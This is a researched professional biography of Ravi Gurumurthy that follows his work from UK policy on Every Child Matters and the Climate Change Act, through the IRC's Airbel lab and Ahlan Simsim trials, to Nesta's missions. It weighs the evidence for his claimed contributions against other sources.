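# Ravi Gurumurthy: a professional biography, from UK government policy to chief executive of Nesta

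## Education and government work, 1999 to 2013: reform by law

Ravi Gurumurthy worked in British government from 1999 to 2013, mostly in Whitehall and briefly for a London council. He then led innovation at the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, for six years. Since December 2019 he has been chief executive of Nesta, an endowed British charity that designs and tests solutions to social problems.

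His biographies still highlight two achievements from his government years. Every Child Matters, a 2003 plan, led English councils to merge their education and children's social care departments. The Climate Change Act 2008 obliges the UK government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by a fixed proportion by 2050. Both worked through legislation, and many other people have a claim to the credit for each.

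### From Demos to the energy department

Gurumurthy completed a bachelor's degree in history at the University of Oxford in 1998, according to *Ravi Gurumurthy*, an entry in The Org's online business directory. This entry is the only evidence for his education, as his official biographies don't mention it.

Gurumurthy's earliest listed job was as a researcher at Demos, a London think tank, where he and Tom Bentley wrote *Destination Unknown* (1999), a report on marginalised young people. According to Tes, the education newspaper, the government had just announced two measures in line with the findings of this and another Demos report: citizenship lessons, and £40 a week for teenagers who stayed on at school. The announcements came before the report was published, so they are poor evidence that it changed anything. Bentley, a former adviser to the education secretary David Blunkett, has a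 stronger claim to influence, because *Broker can give youth a better deal*, in Tes, credited him with the government's plan to give young people personal mentors.

Gurumurthy moved into government in 1999. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation listed him as an adviser to a study that began that year and gave his employer as the Social Exclusion Unit. Tony Blair had set up the unit in 1997 to work on social problems that cut across departments. It started with 12 full-time and four part-time staff under Moira Wallace, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-perm sec Moira Wallace reflects on tackling youth disadvantage under New Labour*. One example of the unit's work is its 1999 report *Bridging the gap*, for which Blair asked it to find out how many 16- to 18-year-olds were outside education, work and training, explain why, and propose ways to reduce the number. Gurumurthy was a project leader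 at the unit, but it is unclear which projects he worked on.

He then headed the children-at-risk team in the Cabinet Office, which worked on what became Every Child Matters. Blair announced that paper in the autumn of 2002 and ministers published it in September 2003, so he must have held the post around then. He next became head of policy and equalities at the London Borough of Hammersmith and Fulham. He told Hashemi, in *Reverse engineer policy from practice*, that he was not in local government long but found it "hugely useful" for seeing how ideas turn into services.

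He then worked for David Miliband as an adviser and speechwriter in three departments. The Org gives no dates for these jobs, but they must fall within Miliband's time in each department. Miliband was at the Office of the Deputy Prime Minister, then responsible for local government, from May 2005; at the environment department, Defra, from May 2006; and at the Foreign Office from June 2007 to May 2010.

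Gurumurthy's last government post was director of strategy at the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), created in October 2008. The firmest date for him there is September 2012, when he spoke at a conference in Beijing. His slides, Gurumurthy (2012), in *Day 2*, show what the strategy work involved. UK law had set a target for 2050, and the department's job was to show ministers how different the ways of meeting it could be. DECC had built a model called the 2050 Calculator to find combinations of technology that would meet the target, and Gurumurthy presented four of them. One relied on 82 gigawatts of wind power and only 16 of nuclear, with insulation for 7.7 million solid-walled homes. Another had 75 gigawatts of nuclear and 20 of wind. A third relied on 40 gigawatts of power stations that capture their carbon. He left for the International Rescue Committee in September 2013.

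### Why put it in law

A government can fund a new programme or issue guidance to change how a public service works, but its successor can quickly drop either one. A statutory duty is harder to remove because it binds the body named in the law until Parliament repeals it, and a court can rule on whether that body has complied. A binding target is a similar legal requirement to achieve an outcome by a set date.

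Gurumurthy still made the case for this long after he left Whitehall. In *How to build an innovation nation* (2024), an essay drawn from an interview, he argued that Britain's winner-takes-all politics makes it easy for each government to rewrite the last one's policies, and that the resulting stop-start pattern is "fatal to innovation". For example, he said heating installers do not train to fit heat pumps because they expect the next subsidy scheme to vanish like the previous one. He cited the net zero target as the exception, because it has a deadline and an official committee that looks ten or twenty years ahead, so ministers have to plan.

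### Every Child Matters and the Children Act 2004

Every Child Matters was a green paper, which sets out government proposals for consultation before legislation. Ministers presented it as their response to the death of Victoria Climbié, a child abused and killed by her carers in 2000. Social services, the police and the NHS had missed twelve chances in ten months to save her. HM Treasury's *Every child matters* (2003) traced her death and a series of earlier ones to the same faults: agencies did not coordinate or share information, nobody had a strong sense of accountability, and front-line staff were coping with vacancies, poor management and too little training.

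The main remedy was to join education and children's social care. Ministers proposed that each council put the two under one director of children's services and make one councillor politically responsible for both. Children's trusts would later add some local health services and Connexions, the youth advice service. A safeguarding board in each area would bring in the police and other outside agencies. The plan also included a common assessment, so that families would not have to repeat their story to each agency; one lead professional for any child known to several specialist services; and a local list of all children, with a single identity number for each. Every service would work towards five outcomes: being healthy, staying safe, enjoying and achieving, making a positive contribution, and economic well-being.

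Charles Clarke, the education secretary, gave Parliament the reasoning: "Lasting change requires new institutional arrangements not initiatives" (Hansard, Lords debate, 8 September 2003). The Children Act 2004 then gave the main proposals legal force. Councils had to appoint a director and set up a safeguarding board, and section 10 required local agencies other than schools to cooperate to improve children's well-being.

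Climbié's death was less central to the plan's origins than the official story implied. Purcell (2016), in a Durham doctoral thesis based on interviews with ministers and officials, traced the plan to the Treasury's work on child poverty. One Treasury official told Purcell that the link to Lord Laming's inquiry into the Climbié case "is just a narrative". Paul Boateng, who led the green paper as chief secretary to the Treasury, had been arguing for closer integration of children's services since 2000, when he chaired a Social Exclusion Unit review of policy on young people. (Gurumurthy worked at the unit around then and may have contributed to the review.) A Treasury review set out four of the five outcomes in July 2002. Officials added the fifth, staying safe, once it was clear what Laming's inquiry would find.

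Gurumurthy has called the green paper the most challenging moment of his career. He told the New Statesman, in *The Policy Ask with Ravi Gurumurthy*, that Jeremy Heywood asked him to lead it when Gurumurthy was 25. Heywood also declared a moratorium on all new policy across government until it was done, he said, which infuriated several cabinet ministers. A moratorium that broad would have been extraordinary, so he may have meant only policy on children. Word then spread that he wanted to move family policy and social services into the education department, under a new children's minister. An unnamed "high-profile politician" wrote to the cabinet demanding that he be sacked, but Heywood later forced the politician to retract.

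The interview calls Heywood "the late cabinet secretary", but he did not hold that post at the time. The government's biography, *Lord Jeremy Heywood*, says he was principal private secretary to the prime minister from 1999 to 2003 and became cabinet secretary only after Gus O'Donnell retired in December 2011. This does not undermine the story, because the principal private secretary runs the prime minister's private office, so a request from Heywood would have carried Blair's authority. Boateng wrote in the green paper that Blair had asked him to lead it too.

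Other accounts confirm the quarrel but not the letter. The Independent reported "turf wars" between the Home Office, Health and Education. In Community Care's *Ministers discuss services shake-up*, Jane Naish of the Royal College of Nursing blamed the paper's delay on arguments over a future children's department. Purcell found that Boateng wanted a new Whitehall department for children and hoped to run it himself. Clarke, new to education, fought to keep his department's resources, and Blair sided with him. In June 2003 Margaret Hodge became the first children's minister, inside Clarke's department. She took over children's social services from Health and family policy from the Home Office, according to Community Care's *Children's services boosted as Hodge lands new post*.

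Gurumurthy says he proposed this arrangement, but Boateng wanted a different one. The two may have disagreed, or Gurumurthy's version may have been the compromise. Memories of the episode are not wholly reliable. The Independent reported that Boateng favoured a national child protection agency in 2003, yet Boateng was Purcell's source for the statement that Laming's proposal for a national agency had no support among ministers. Gurumurthy is the only source for the moratorium and the demand for his dismissal.

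His claim to have "led" Every Child Matters is fair if he headed the team, as he did according to The Org, because he then probably ran the drafting while the politicians took the decisions. Boateng was the political lead. He chaired the Cabinet Office sub-committee responsible for the draft and answered for the team in Parliament. John Denham, the minister for young people, had day-to-day control of the team at the start, according to Community Care, a magazine for social workers. In his statement, Clarke thanked Boateng, Hodge and "officials across Whitehall" without naming any official, but this is weak evidence against Gurumurthy's claim because ministers seldom name officials.

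The government's biography of him, *Ravi Gurumurthy*, also credits him with leading the creation of the Children Act, but nothing else in the public record shows that he was in charge of the legislation. By the time of the bill, the work had passed to a new directorate in the education department under Hodge, and his next listed post was in Hammersmith and Fulham. He may have stayed for part of the legislation.

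Purcell credits the law with significant change in both Whitehall and town halls, over the objections of the councils' own associations. Its weak point was child protection, the subject of Laming's inquiry. Ministers rejected the recommendation Laming considered most important, a national agency for children and families. They concentrated on services that every child uses, and gave little thought to the staffing and management of social work. Clarke conceded to Purcell that the approach was not targeted enough on the small number of children in danger, saying "I think that was a failure". Dame Moira Gibb remembered telling a colleague at the time that they were "building all of this on sand". She later chaired a task force on social work after another notorious death, that of Baby P.

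Appointments made this worse. *Why Parties and Policies Matter and Networks Don't* (Purcell, 2013) cites earlier research that found only a quarter of the first directors of children's services had a background in social work; most came from education. Schools were exempt from the duty to cooperate because Blair was trying to free them from council control at the same time as Every Child Matters was meant to tie them in. Gordon Brown's government removed the exemption in 2009.

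Some of this was foreseeable in 2003. Baroness Blatch, replying for the Conservatives in the Lords, welcomed the plan but was nervous about its "complicated web of bodies, lines of accountability and bureaucracy", and pointed out that the statement did not cover cost. Purcell's evidence comes largely from the people who made and ran the policy, so it is good on what they attended to and neglected, but it cannot show whether fewer children came to harm.

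### The Climate Change Act 2008

The Climate Change Act requires the secretary of state to ensure that the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are at least a set percentage below their 1990 level. Because a target four decades away puts little pressure on whoever is in office, the Act also requires the government to set carbon budgets, which cap total emissions over five-year periods. Five years is long enough for the effects of a cold winter or a recession to average out. The government must set each budget about twelve years before it begins. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament on progress each year.

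The committee's role is advisory. David Cameron, as leader of the opposition, had campaigned for independent experts to set the targets, but the Act left that power with the government, as Carbon Brief's *Factcheck what the Climate Change Act does and does not mean* explains. A government can reject the committee's advice, but must do so publicly.

The draft bill of 2007 proposed cutting emissions by 60 per cent by 2050, and ministers raised the target to 80 per cent before the Act passed. In 2019 Parliament raised it to 100 per cent, or net zero, which means the country must remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. The 2019 change needed only a short order amending the Act, and The Spectator complained that it went through "with minimal debate".

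Gurumurthy told the New Statesman that he was "one of the architects" of the Act, which he called "the world's first piece of climate legislation". That overstates it, since Britain itself had passed a Climate Change and Sustainable Energy Act in 2006. But the 2008 Act was the first national law of its kind with legally binding emission reductions, according to *Green legislation*, a case study by the Centre for Public Impact.

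It is plausible that Gurumurthy was "one of the architects" of the Act. Miliband was environment secretary when the government published the draft bill in March 2007, and Gurumurthy was advising him and writing his speeches at Defra. By the time the bill reached Parliament that November, Miliband was at the Foreign Office. So Gurumurthy most likely helped design the bill and win early support for it, though the size of his contribution is unclear. His later job at DECC doesn't show whether he helped shape the Act, because the department was only weeks old when the Act became law.

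Many others contributed to the Act. David Miliband brought in Bryony Worthington, a former Friends of the Earth campaigner, who described the work in BusinessGreen's *Ten years on* as probably the most productive six months of her life. Miliband also had to persuade Brown, then chancellor, to accept legally binding targets. Hilary Benn followed Miliband at Defra. When Ed Miliband, David's brother, took over the new energy department, he praised Benn for having "led Britain's work on climate change", in a statement reproduced in IEMA's *Miliband steps up to the mark* (2008). The Spectator, which dislikes the Act, says Ed Miliband drove it through the Commons.

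The evidence for Gurumurthy's role, by contrast, comes from his own account and from biographical notes, which credit him with more than he claims. The government's note describes him as "leading" the creation of the climate legislation, and Nuffield College's *Ravi Gurumurthy*, the page for his visiting fellowship at Oxford, has nearly the same sentence. The similar wording suggests a common text, so having both adds little evidence, and his own phrase is safer to use.

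Assessments of the Act have been more favourable than those of Every Child Matters. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) reviewed its record for CCCEP, a research centre shared by the University of Leeds and the London School of Economics. CCCEP's summary, published under the same title (2018), called the Act "instrumental in advancing climate action" and said other countries could learn from its structure. It also concluded, a year before Parliament adopted net zero, that the Act would need reform if Britain was to meet its international obligations.

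The committee's own achievements are less certain. It is the oldest body of its type, and more than 40 countries now have one. Dudley (2024) analysed 700 of the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020 and notes that scholars often call such bodies critical to climate policy but know very little about their influence, especially on adaptation to a warmer climate.

The Act has also depended on agreement between the main parties, which a law cannot guarantee. Labour passed it with strong cross-party support, at a time when Cameron was using climate change to improve the Conservatives' image, and for years neither main party wanted to undo it. That agreement has since ended. Kemi Badenoch, as Conservative leader, pledged to repeal the Act, which a government with a Commons majority could do by ordinary legislation. In 2026 it was still in force, and Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change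 Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, counted the committee among the country's key climate authorities.

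## The International Rescue Committee and the move to Nesta, 2013 to 2019: testing before scaling

Gurumurthy left Whitehall to work for David Miliband again, this time at the International Rescue Committee (IRC). In March 2013 the IRC announced that Miliband would become its president that September (International Rescue Committee, 2013), and Gurumurthy joined later that year. The IRC, founded in 1933, runs health, education and other programmes for people in wars and disasters, and helps decide where refugees newly arrived in the United States will live. By 2018 it had an annual budget of $800 million and worked in about 30 countries, according to *Innovation at IRC*, an interview with Gurumurthy for the development news site Devex (Cheney, 2018).

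The IRC hired him as vice president for strategy and innovation. He led a review of its strategy, which created the post of chief innovation officer, and took up that post in June 2016. He told Cheney that his job was to improve outcomes for people in crisis by whatever route worked best, even if another organisation ran the programme.

### Airbel

In September 2016 the IRC launched Airbel, a research and development centre named after the Villa Air-Bel near Marseille, where Varian Fry sheltered people escaping occupied France in the 1940s. The International Rescue Committee (2016) set Airbel a goal of six "breakthrough solutions" in five years but did not specify how large an improvement would count as a breakthrough, so it is hard to judge whether Airbel met the goal. The first projects covered violence against women and children, jobs for Syrian refugees in Jordan, immunisation in Uganda,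 malnutrition, education and cash aid.

By 2018 Airbel had about 15 people in New York and Washington and a smaller group in Jordan and Lebanon. Gurumurthy recruited mainly for three skills: behavioural science, design and business strategy. He hired from leading consulting firms to make the IRC less reliant on outsiders. He put the disciplines on the same teams so that designers would measure more and researchers would prototype more. Airbel was semi-autonomous. Gurumurthy reasoned that an innovation team without independence ends up supporting field offices and loses control of an idea once it is running.

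Gurumurthy is more accurately described as Airbel's co-founder than as its founder, the term Nesta used when announcing his appointment in 2019. *Ravi Gurumurthy*, a later biography on the site of Bloomberg's CityLab conference, calls him a co-founder, and Airbel Impact Lab's *About Us* gives the same credit to Jeannie Annan, a psychologist who now leads the IRC's research and innovation. Airbel has since grown to more than 100 people.

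### Design, test and scale

Gurumurthy described innovation to Cheney as three stages, designing, testing and scaling, with many revisions in between.

Airbel staff began the design process by studying the problem and its setting, reading the existing research and asking whether a new technology could change the outcome. Airbel took on a problem only if it was severe, had no acceptable solution and might be solved by a breakthrough within five years. There also had to be some evidence that a solution could spread, and the IRC and its partners had to be the best people to develop it.

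Testing means measuring whether the solution changes the outcome, and at what cost. The strongest method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the programme, so that those who get it and those who don't are alike in other respects. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the programme caused the difference.

An algorithm that Gurumurthy described to Cheney shows why this stage matters. It matched refugees with places where they were likely to find work. He had expected a marginal gain, but the results showed a 40 per cent improvement. Stanford University's Immigration Policy Lab developed the algorithm and Airbel piloted it, according to Airbel Impact Lab's *Placement Algorithm*. The 40 per cent figure was a projection. Stanford University reports that the researchers raised "projected employment" by roughly 40 per cent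 in the United States and 75 per cent in Switzerland.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues published the first randomised trial of the method in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026), which covered 2,000 cases in Switzerland. Over three years, refugees whose placement officers received the algorithm's recommendation were employed for about 10 per cent more months than the control group, who were employed for 22.3 per cent of months on average. The gain was about 17 per cent for those placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic. The researchers consider this a conservative test, because the Swiss data lacked refugees' education and languages and strict quotas limited the choice of canton. The 10 per cent gain is also not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 75 per cent, because the measures differ. Even so, the method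 works, but the early figures were a poor guide to the size of its effect.

Gurumurthy expected the IRC's partners to do most of the scaling, which means getting a proven solution to many more people. "Real scale involves partnerships," he told Cheney. For a project to prevent violence between couples, his team studied what led to the violence and wrote materials to help couples talk about sex and money. It then chose pastors, who already counselled couples before marriage, to deliver them. World Vision, a Christian aid charity, joined because it had relationships with faith leaders.

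Airbel's method has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to reform by law. The Children Act applied to every council in England, which guaranteed its reach but left no unreformed councils for comparison. Airbel's method produces better evidence, but no government or charity has to adopt what works. It also differs from an ordinary pilot, which often ends when its grant does. Before testing a solution, Airbel's team has to think about who could deliver it widely and at what cost.

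### The $100 million award

The IRC's largest project during Gurumurthy's time there did not follow this order. In December 2017 the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave $100 million to the IRC and Sesame Workshop, the makers of *Sesame Street*, to help young children displaced by the Syrian war. They had won 100&Change, a competition that drew 1,904 proposals, each addressing one large problem. "My team is about making small bets initially and then gradually bigger bets," Gurumurthy told Cheney, but this was "going straight to big bets".

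There had been some groundwork. The partners had done research for a pilot in Jordan, according to Early Childhood Matters, and the IRC had run a home-visiting programme for parents there since 2016. The plan was still far larger than anything they had tried. The International Rescue Committee (2017) described three parts, to run over five years in Jordan, Lebanon, Iraq and Syria:

- a new Arabic version of *Sesame Street* and other media, for an estimated 9.4 million children;
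- home visits and support sessions for 800,000 caregivers;
- child development centres which, together with the home visits, would reach 1.5 million of the most vulnerable children.

Gurumurthy told the New Statesman that winning the award was the "most fulfilling work" of his career. His exact part in the bid is unclear. Miliband and Sherrie Westin, a senior executive at Sesame Workshop, recall making the final pitch themselves. The programme was called Ahlan Simsim, Arabic for "Welcome Sesame". Its television series began in February 2020, when Gurumurthy was already at Nesta, so other people ran nearly all of the delivery.

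Covid-19 then halted in-person services, and staff switched to phone calls, text messages and WhatsApp. According to a summary on the site of Lever for Change, a philanthropic organisation, the programme gave direct services to more than 3 million children and caregivers, compared with the 2.3 million originally planned. The series reached over 9 million children in the four countries, close to the target, and 27 million across the Middle East and North Africa. These are the partners' own figures, and they cover very different kinds of contact, as a direct service could now be a phone call instead of a home visit.

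### What the trials found

Global TIES for Children, a research centre at New York University, ran three randomised trials of parts of the programme. Gurumurthy had left before any of the results came out. The IRC and Sesame Workshop collaborated on the research, and MacArthur paid for the programme, so the trials were not fully independent. But they were large, and the researchers published the failures along with the successes.

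The best results came from Lebanon. Global TIES for Children's *Lessons and Impacts of a Remote Early Childhood Education Program* (2023) covers 1,606 families with children aged five or six, 96 per cent of them Syrian, in areas with little or no preschool. For 11 weeks in 2022, teachers held group calls two or three times a week with five or six caregivers, who then did activities with their children at home. A second group got these calls plus a weekly parenting session, and a control group got nothing until the trial ended.

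| Outcome | Remote preschool | Remote preschool plus parenting sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall development | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Literacy | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Numeracy | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Social and emotional skills | 0.36 | no significant effect |
| Motor skills | 0.21 | no significant effect |
| Play | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Cost to the IRC per child | $260 | $550 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely children's scores vary. An effect of 0.45 means the average child in the programme did better than about two-thirds of the control group. The parenting sessions more than doubled the cost without improving children's results, although families who had them were twice as likely as the control group to say nobody had spanked the child in the past month. Neither version reduced caregivers' stress, depression or anxiety.

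Global TIES for Children's *Ahlan Simsim Findings* calls the gains "comparable to a year of in-person preschool programs". The trial did not include an in-person preschool, so the comparison is with effects that other researchers measured elsewhere. The trial also did not measure whether the gains last, because testing ended within three weeks of the final lesson. Caregivers were present when researchers tested the children by video call, and most admitted feeling an urge to help. The researchers were fairly confident that this was equally common in every group.

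The television series had a narrower effect. Global TIES for Children's *Lessons and Impacts of Ahlan Simsim TV Program in Pre-Primary Classrooms* (2023) reports a trial in 216 Jordanian schools, with 4,313 families. Half the schools showed 26 episodes, twice each, over 12 weeks. Their pupils became better at naming the emotion in a picture and at recognising what a character in a story would feel, with effects the researchers describe as small to moderate. They were no better at picking out the face that matched a named emotion. The episodes taught six ways of managing strong feelings, but the children mentioned only one, breathing, more often. Lever for Change's summary says children learned to "apply" a coping strategy, but the researchers only asked them what they or a character should do.

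It cost $3 a child to show the series, excluding production, so even a small benefit could be good value. But 97 per cent of the families were Jordanian, so the trial could not measure the effect on Syrian children, whom MacArthur's money was meant to help.

Parenting advice by phone had the weakest results. In *Cluster randomized controlled trial of a phone-based caregiver support and parenting program*, 99 health volunteers in Jordan called 2,298 caregivers three times a month for six months. All the calls covered health and nutrition, and half the volunteers also gave parenting advice. The parenting advice slightly reduced symptoms of depression, by 0.11 standard deviations, and had no other significant effect.

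All three trials tested remote lessons, phone calls or classroom television. None tested the home visits and centres that were central to the original bid.

Some specialists doubted the whole approach. Dawn Chatty, an emerita professor at Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Much Good Can $100 Million Do?* (2023) that talking about the past to heal is a Western idea, and that the money would have done more good against domestic violence. The Jordanian trial gives the critics some support on language, because the word the series used for "frustration" is closer to "despair" in Arabic. Westin replied that regional educators and psychologists had helped write the scripts. Miliband argued that families wanted the services and called this "the ultimate proof", but demand is not proof by Airbel's own standard, since a popular programme can still fail to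 help. He also conceded that the partners had no money for a long-term study.

### A simpler treatment for malnutrition

The IRC's work on acute malnutrition followed the intended order more closely. Aid agencies usually treat severe and moderate cases in separate programmes, with different foods. UNICEF supports treatment for severe cases and the World Food Programme for moderate ones, and a moderately malnourished child may get no help until their condition becomes severe. IRC researchers and their partners first analysed records from five countries to see how much food recovering children needed, then designed a single treatment with one product and two doses. A health worker measures around the child's upper arm and gives two sachets a day if it is under 11.5 centimetres, or one if it is between 11.5 and 12.5.

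*A simplified, combined protocol versus standard treatment for acute malnutrition in children* (Bailey, Opondo and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 24 clinics in Kenya and South Sudan, with 4,110 children. The simpler treatment would count as nearly as good as the standard one if its recovery rate was no more than 10 percentage points lower. Among children who completed treatment, 76.3 per cent recovered on the simpler treatment and 73.5 per cent on the standard one. The margin of error for the difference ran from 5 points worse to 10 points better, which was within the limit. Each recovery cost $918 with the simpler treatment and $1,041 with the standard one, and death rates were the same. The main weakness is that about four in ten children in each group did not complete treatment.

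Jeanette Bailey of the IRC led the trial. It enrolled children while Gurumurthy was chief innovation officer and was published in July 2020, after he had left. Scaling the treatment has been slower. *Effectiveness and Coverage of Severe Acute Malnutrition Treatment with a Simplified Protocol* described a study in which health workers in Niger used a version of it in 2020 and 2021. But *Simplifying and optimising management of acute malnutrition in children*, which set out plans for a further trial there, noted that such treatments departed from official guidance and that experts had not agreed on them.

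### The move to Nesta

Nesta named Gurumurthy as its next chief executive in August 2019, and he started that December. He succeeded Geoff Mulgan, who had run it since 2011. Nesta was a public body reporting to government until 2012, when it became an independent charity under Mulgan, according to Civil Society News' *Ravi Gurumurthy to join Nesta as chief executive* (2019). Nesta had an endowment, invested money that supports its work, so it depended less than the IRC on winning grants.

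In Nesta's announcement, the chair of the trustees, Sir John Gieve, asked for continuity but set no targets. He said Gurumurthy's record of "strategic thinking and innovation" would help him build on Mulgan's work, and named climate change and the loss of trust in big institutions as challenges. He was confident that Nesta would "nurture the best innovations, show that they work and collaborate to scale", which is close to Airbel's method.

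Nesta then employed more than 300 people and spent over £40 million a year. The MacArthur grant had provided an average of $20 million a year for one programme for young children in four countries, whereas Nesta had to spread its budget across innovation policy, health, education, government innovation, and the creative economy and arts. Gurumurthy narrowed this range to three missions in 2021.

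## Nesta's refocus since 2021: three missions with deadlines

In early 2021, just over a year after Gurumurthy arrived, Nesta replaced its wide range of programmes with three targets for the UK to meet by 2030. The targets were to make poor children as ready for school as their peers, halve the share of people with obesity, and cut household carbon emissions to 28 per cent below their 2019 level.

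Nesta calls these missions. Each is a measurable social outcome with a deadline, around which Nesta organises its staff and money. Its obesity mission fails unless obesity falls by half, whereas a foundation that only has obesity as a grant theme can fund excellent work on the subject and count that as a success even if obesity rises. When it launched the strategy, Nesta accepted that its goals "may seem unrealistically ambitious" and hoped they would act as a "lodestar".

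Labour also built its 2024 election campaign around five missions, which overlap with Nesta's on early childhood and clean energy. Unlike a government, Nesta cannot tax, regulate or legislate to achieve its aims. Its whole group spent £73.6 million in 2024/25, the latest year in the Charity Commission's *Charity overview NESTA* as of August 2026. Nesta therefore depends on ministers, councils and companies for most of what its targets require.

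### How the targets changed

Nesta set out the original targets in *A fairer start*. By the time of its strategy update, Nesta (2025) had reworded two of them.

| Mission | Target for 2030, set in 2021 | Wording in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A fairer start | No gap in school readiness between children born into deprivation and their peers, with similar gains at 16 for pupils on free school meals | From 2030, every child has the same chance of developing fully in the early years |
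| A healthy life | Halve the prevalence of obesity | No change |
| A sustainable future | Cut household carbon emissions by 28 per cent from 2019 levels and be on track for zero by 2048 | Cut home carbon emissions by 30 per cent from 2019 levels |

Nesta says the new wording on children is just as ambitious and suits the different nations of the UK better. It no longer includes the promise about 16-year-olds. It is also vaguer, because somebody has to define "the same chance" before researchers can measure it, whereas they can measure a gap in school readiness every year.

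The obesity target rests on a calculation that quite small changes in diet would be enough. In 2021 Nesta projected that eating 250 fewer calories a day would move half of adults with obesity into a healthier weight class. Its later modelling put the necessary cut at 216 calories, or 8.5 per cent, for people with excess weight. In 2021 it also expected about ten million people to gain nearly two healthy years each, or almost 20 million years in total, but its 2025 estimate was 400,000 years. Unless the two estimates cover very different periods, the 2021 figure was a large overestimate.

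Nesta calculated in 2021 that the UK had to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19 million tonnes a year by 2030. At least 5 million households would have to switch to low-carbon heating, and more than 10 million would need new insulation. About 25,000 households a year were switching their heating at the time.

### Acting directly

For most of its history, Nesta had helped other people to innovate. Hassan Pesaran, a manager in its strategy unit, explained in Nesta's *What have we learned about doing mission-driven strategy so far?* why this changed. By 2021, he wrote, many organisations accepted the value of social innovation, but there were too few examples of it working on a large scale. Gieve and Gurumurthy wrote in Nesta's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2021) that the existing work had impressed them, but that a tighter focus would achieve more.

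Nesta now works in three roles. As an innovation partner, it assigns designers, data scientists and behavioural scientists to work on a problem with the organisation facing it. Its first partners on early childhood included councils in Leeds, York and Manchester. One question in that work was what would happen if families had to opt out of a health visitor's check instead of opting in.

As a venture builder, Nesta starts companies and invests in young ones. In 2021 it planned to create three companies a year and invest in four to six others. By the 2025 update it had created nine and invested in 16, so it was somewhat behind on new companies. Most are still small. Furbnow, which helps people renovate their homes to save energy, had passed £600,000 in annual revenue by March 2025, and Mealia, a meal-planning service, had 30,000 users.

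As a system shaper, Nesta tries to change policy, regulation, funding and public attitudes. For example, planning rules in England made heat pumps harder to install, and fear of noise was one obstacle to relaxing them. Nesta commissioned modelling of many heat pumps running near each other, which found no noticeable effect on noise levels even in the worst case. Nesta says this helped reassure the government, which then eased the rules. The evidence for Nesta's influence is feedback from civil servants, which is hard to check.

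Nesta scaled down some teams and activities to make room for the missions, in what Gieve and Gurumurthy called "a significant restructuring". Accelerating Ideas, one of its landmark programmes, closed in the same year, perhaps for separate reasons. All of this comes from Nesta, which had reason to describe the upheaval gently.

Nesta later cut back its impact investing, which means buying stakes in companies that it expects to do some social good. In March 2021 it committed £50 million over five years to these investments. It stopped making new ones about a year early, according to its *Annual report and accounts* (2025), and told the team to concentrate on getting a return from the 40 or so it already had. The team had just brought in Nesta's largest ever return from a single venture, proceeds of £18.7 million from the sale of Featurespace, but that company detects financial fraud, which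 is unrelated to any of the missions.

Nesta is also spending its endowment faster. It drew £35.4 million in 2024/25, up from £29.6 million the year before, and acknowledged that at this rate the endowment was not fully keeping pace with inflation. The fund still held £418 million, above the £260 million that Nesta aims to protect under its trust deed.

### Buying the Behavioural Insights Team

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), often called the Nudge Unit, began in 2010 as a seven-person government team that applied behavioural science to policy. Nesta helped it become a separate company in 2014 and took a 30 per cent stake. Nesta became the sole owner in December 2021, according to Impactpool's *BIT*. The Behavioural Insights Team says Nesta paid £15.4 million for the other 70 per cent, a price that valued the whole company at £22 million. Of that £15.4 million, the Cabinet Office received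 £6.6 million, a trust for employees £6.05 million and individual shareholders £2.75 million.

Nesta bought BIT because, in Gurumurthy's view, all three missions depend on behaviour, from how people heat their homes to how parents and teachers treat children. BIT had also run more than 700 randomised trials, the kind of testing he had promoted at the IRC. It remained a commercial consultancy with about 250 staff, and Nesta said its profits would go to social projects.

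The investment went badly at first. In the year to March 2024 Nesta cut its valuation of BIT by £4.4 million, a fifth of the whole company's value at the sale, and blamed staff turnover and the economy. It restored £0.8 million the following year after BIT won new contracts. In June 2024 BIT announced that its founding director, David Halpern, was stepping down. Sanders (2024), in *The end of an area for evidence-based government*, called him "the Michael Jordan of behavioural insights" and said any attempt to replicate him would fail. Sanders was BIT's first chief scientist, so this is a friend's tribute, but it shows how closely people identified BIT with Halpern.

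According to Nuffield College's profile, *Ravi Gurumurthy*, Gurumurthy "also leads" BIT. He is chief executive of the whole Nesta group, which includes BIT, but it is unclear how much of BIT's daily management he does.

Much of BIT's work, including one of its best recent results, falls outside the missions and their British targets. In Uruguay it helped primary schools to involve parents and gave teachers easy access to each pupil's record of absences. In a randomised trial with more than 28,000 pupils in 210 schools, this cut absences by 6 per cent. The programme is now spreading to the whole country, which makes it a good example of design, test and scale.

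### The boiler campaign

Nesta's best-known attempt at large-scale change, the Money Saving Boiler Challenge, began in October 2022, when energy bills were very high. It asked people with condensing combi boilers to lower the flow temperature, which is the temperature of the water sent to the radiators. These boilers recover heat from their exhaust gases, but only if the water returns from the radiators below about 54°C. Most have a flow temperature of 70 to 80°C, which is too hot for this to work well. Laboratory tests and modelling suggested that lowering it to 60°C would cut a home's gas use by about 8 per cent. Nesta built an online tool that showed people how to do it.

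During the campaign, Gurumurthy told the New Statesman how much it could save if 10 million homes took part. Nesta later published its own estimate of the results in *Money saving boiler challenge*.

| | Gurumurthy's figures for 10 million homes | Nesta's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 10 million | 3.1 million |
| Money saved in a year | £1 billion | nearly £300 million |
| Carbon dioxide saved in a year | 1.7 million tonnes | 500,000 tonnes |
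| Money saved per home | £100 | £97 |
| Carbon dioxide saved per home | 170 kg | 161 kg |

Nearly all the difference comes from the number of homes, which was less than a third of Gurumurthy's figure. His figure was more a hope than a forecast, since he had said what would happen "if" the idea reached that many people. The campaign's stated aim was just over one million homes, and Nesta estimates that it reached three times that.

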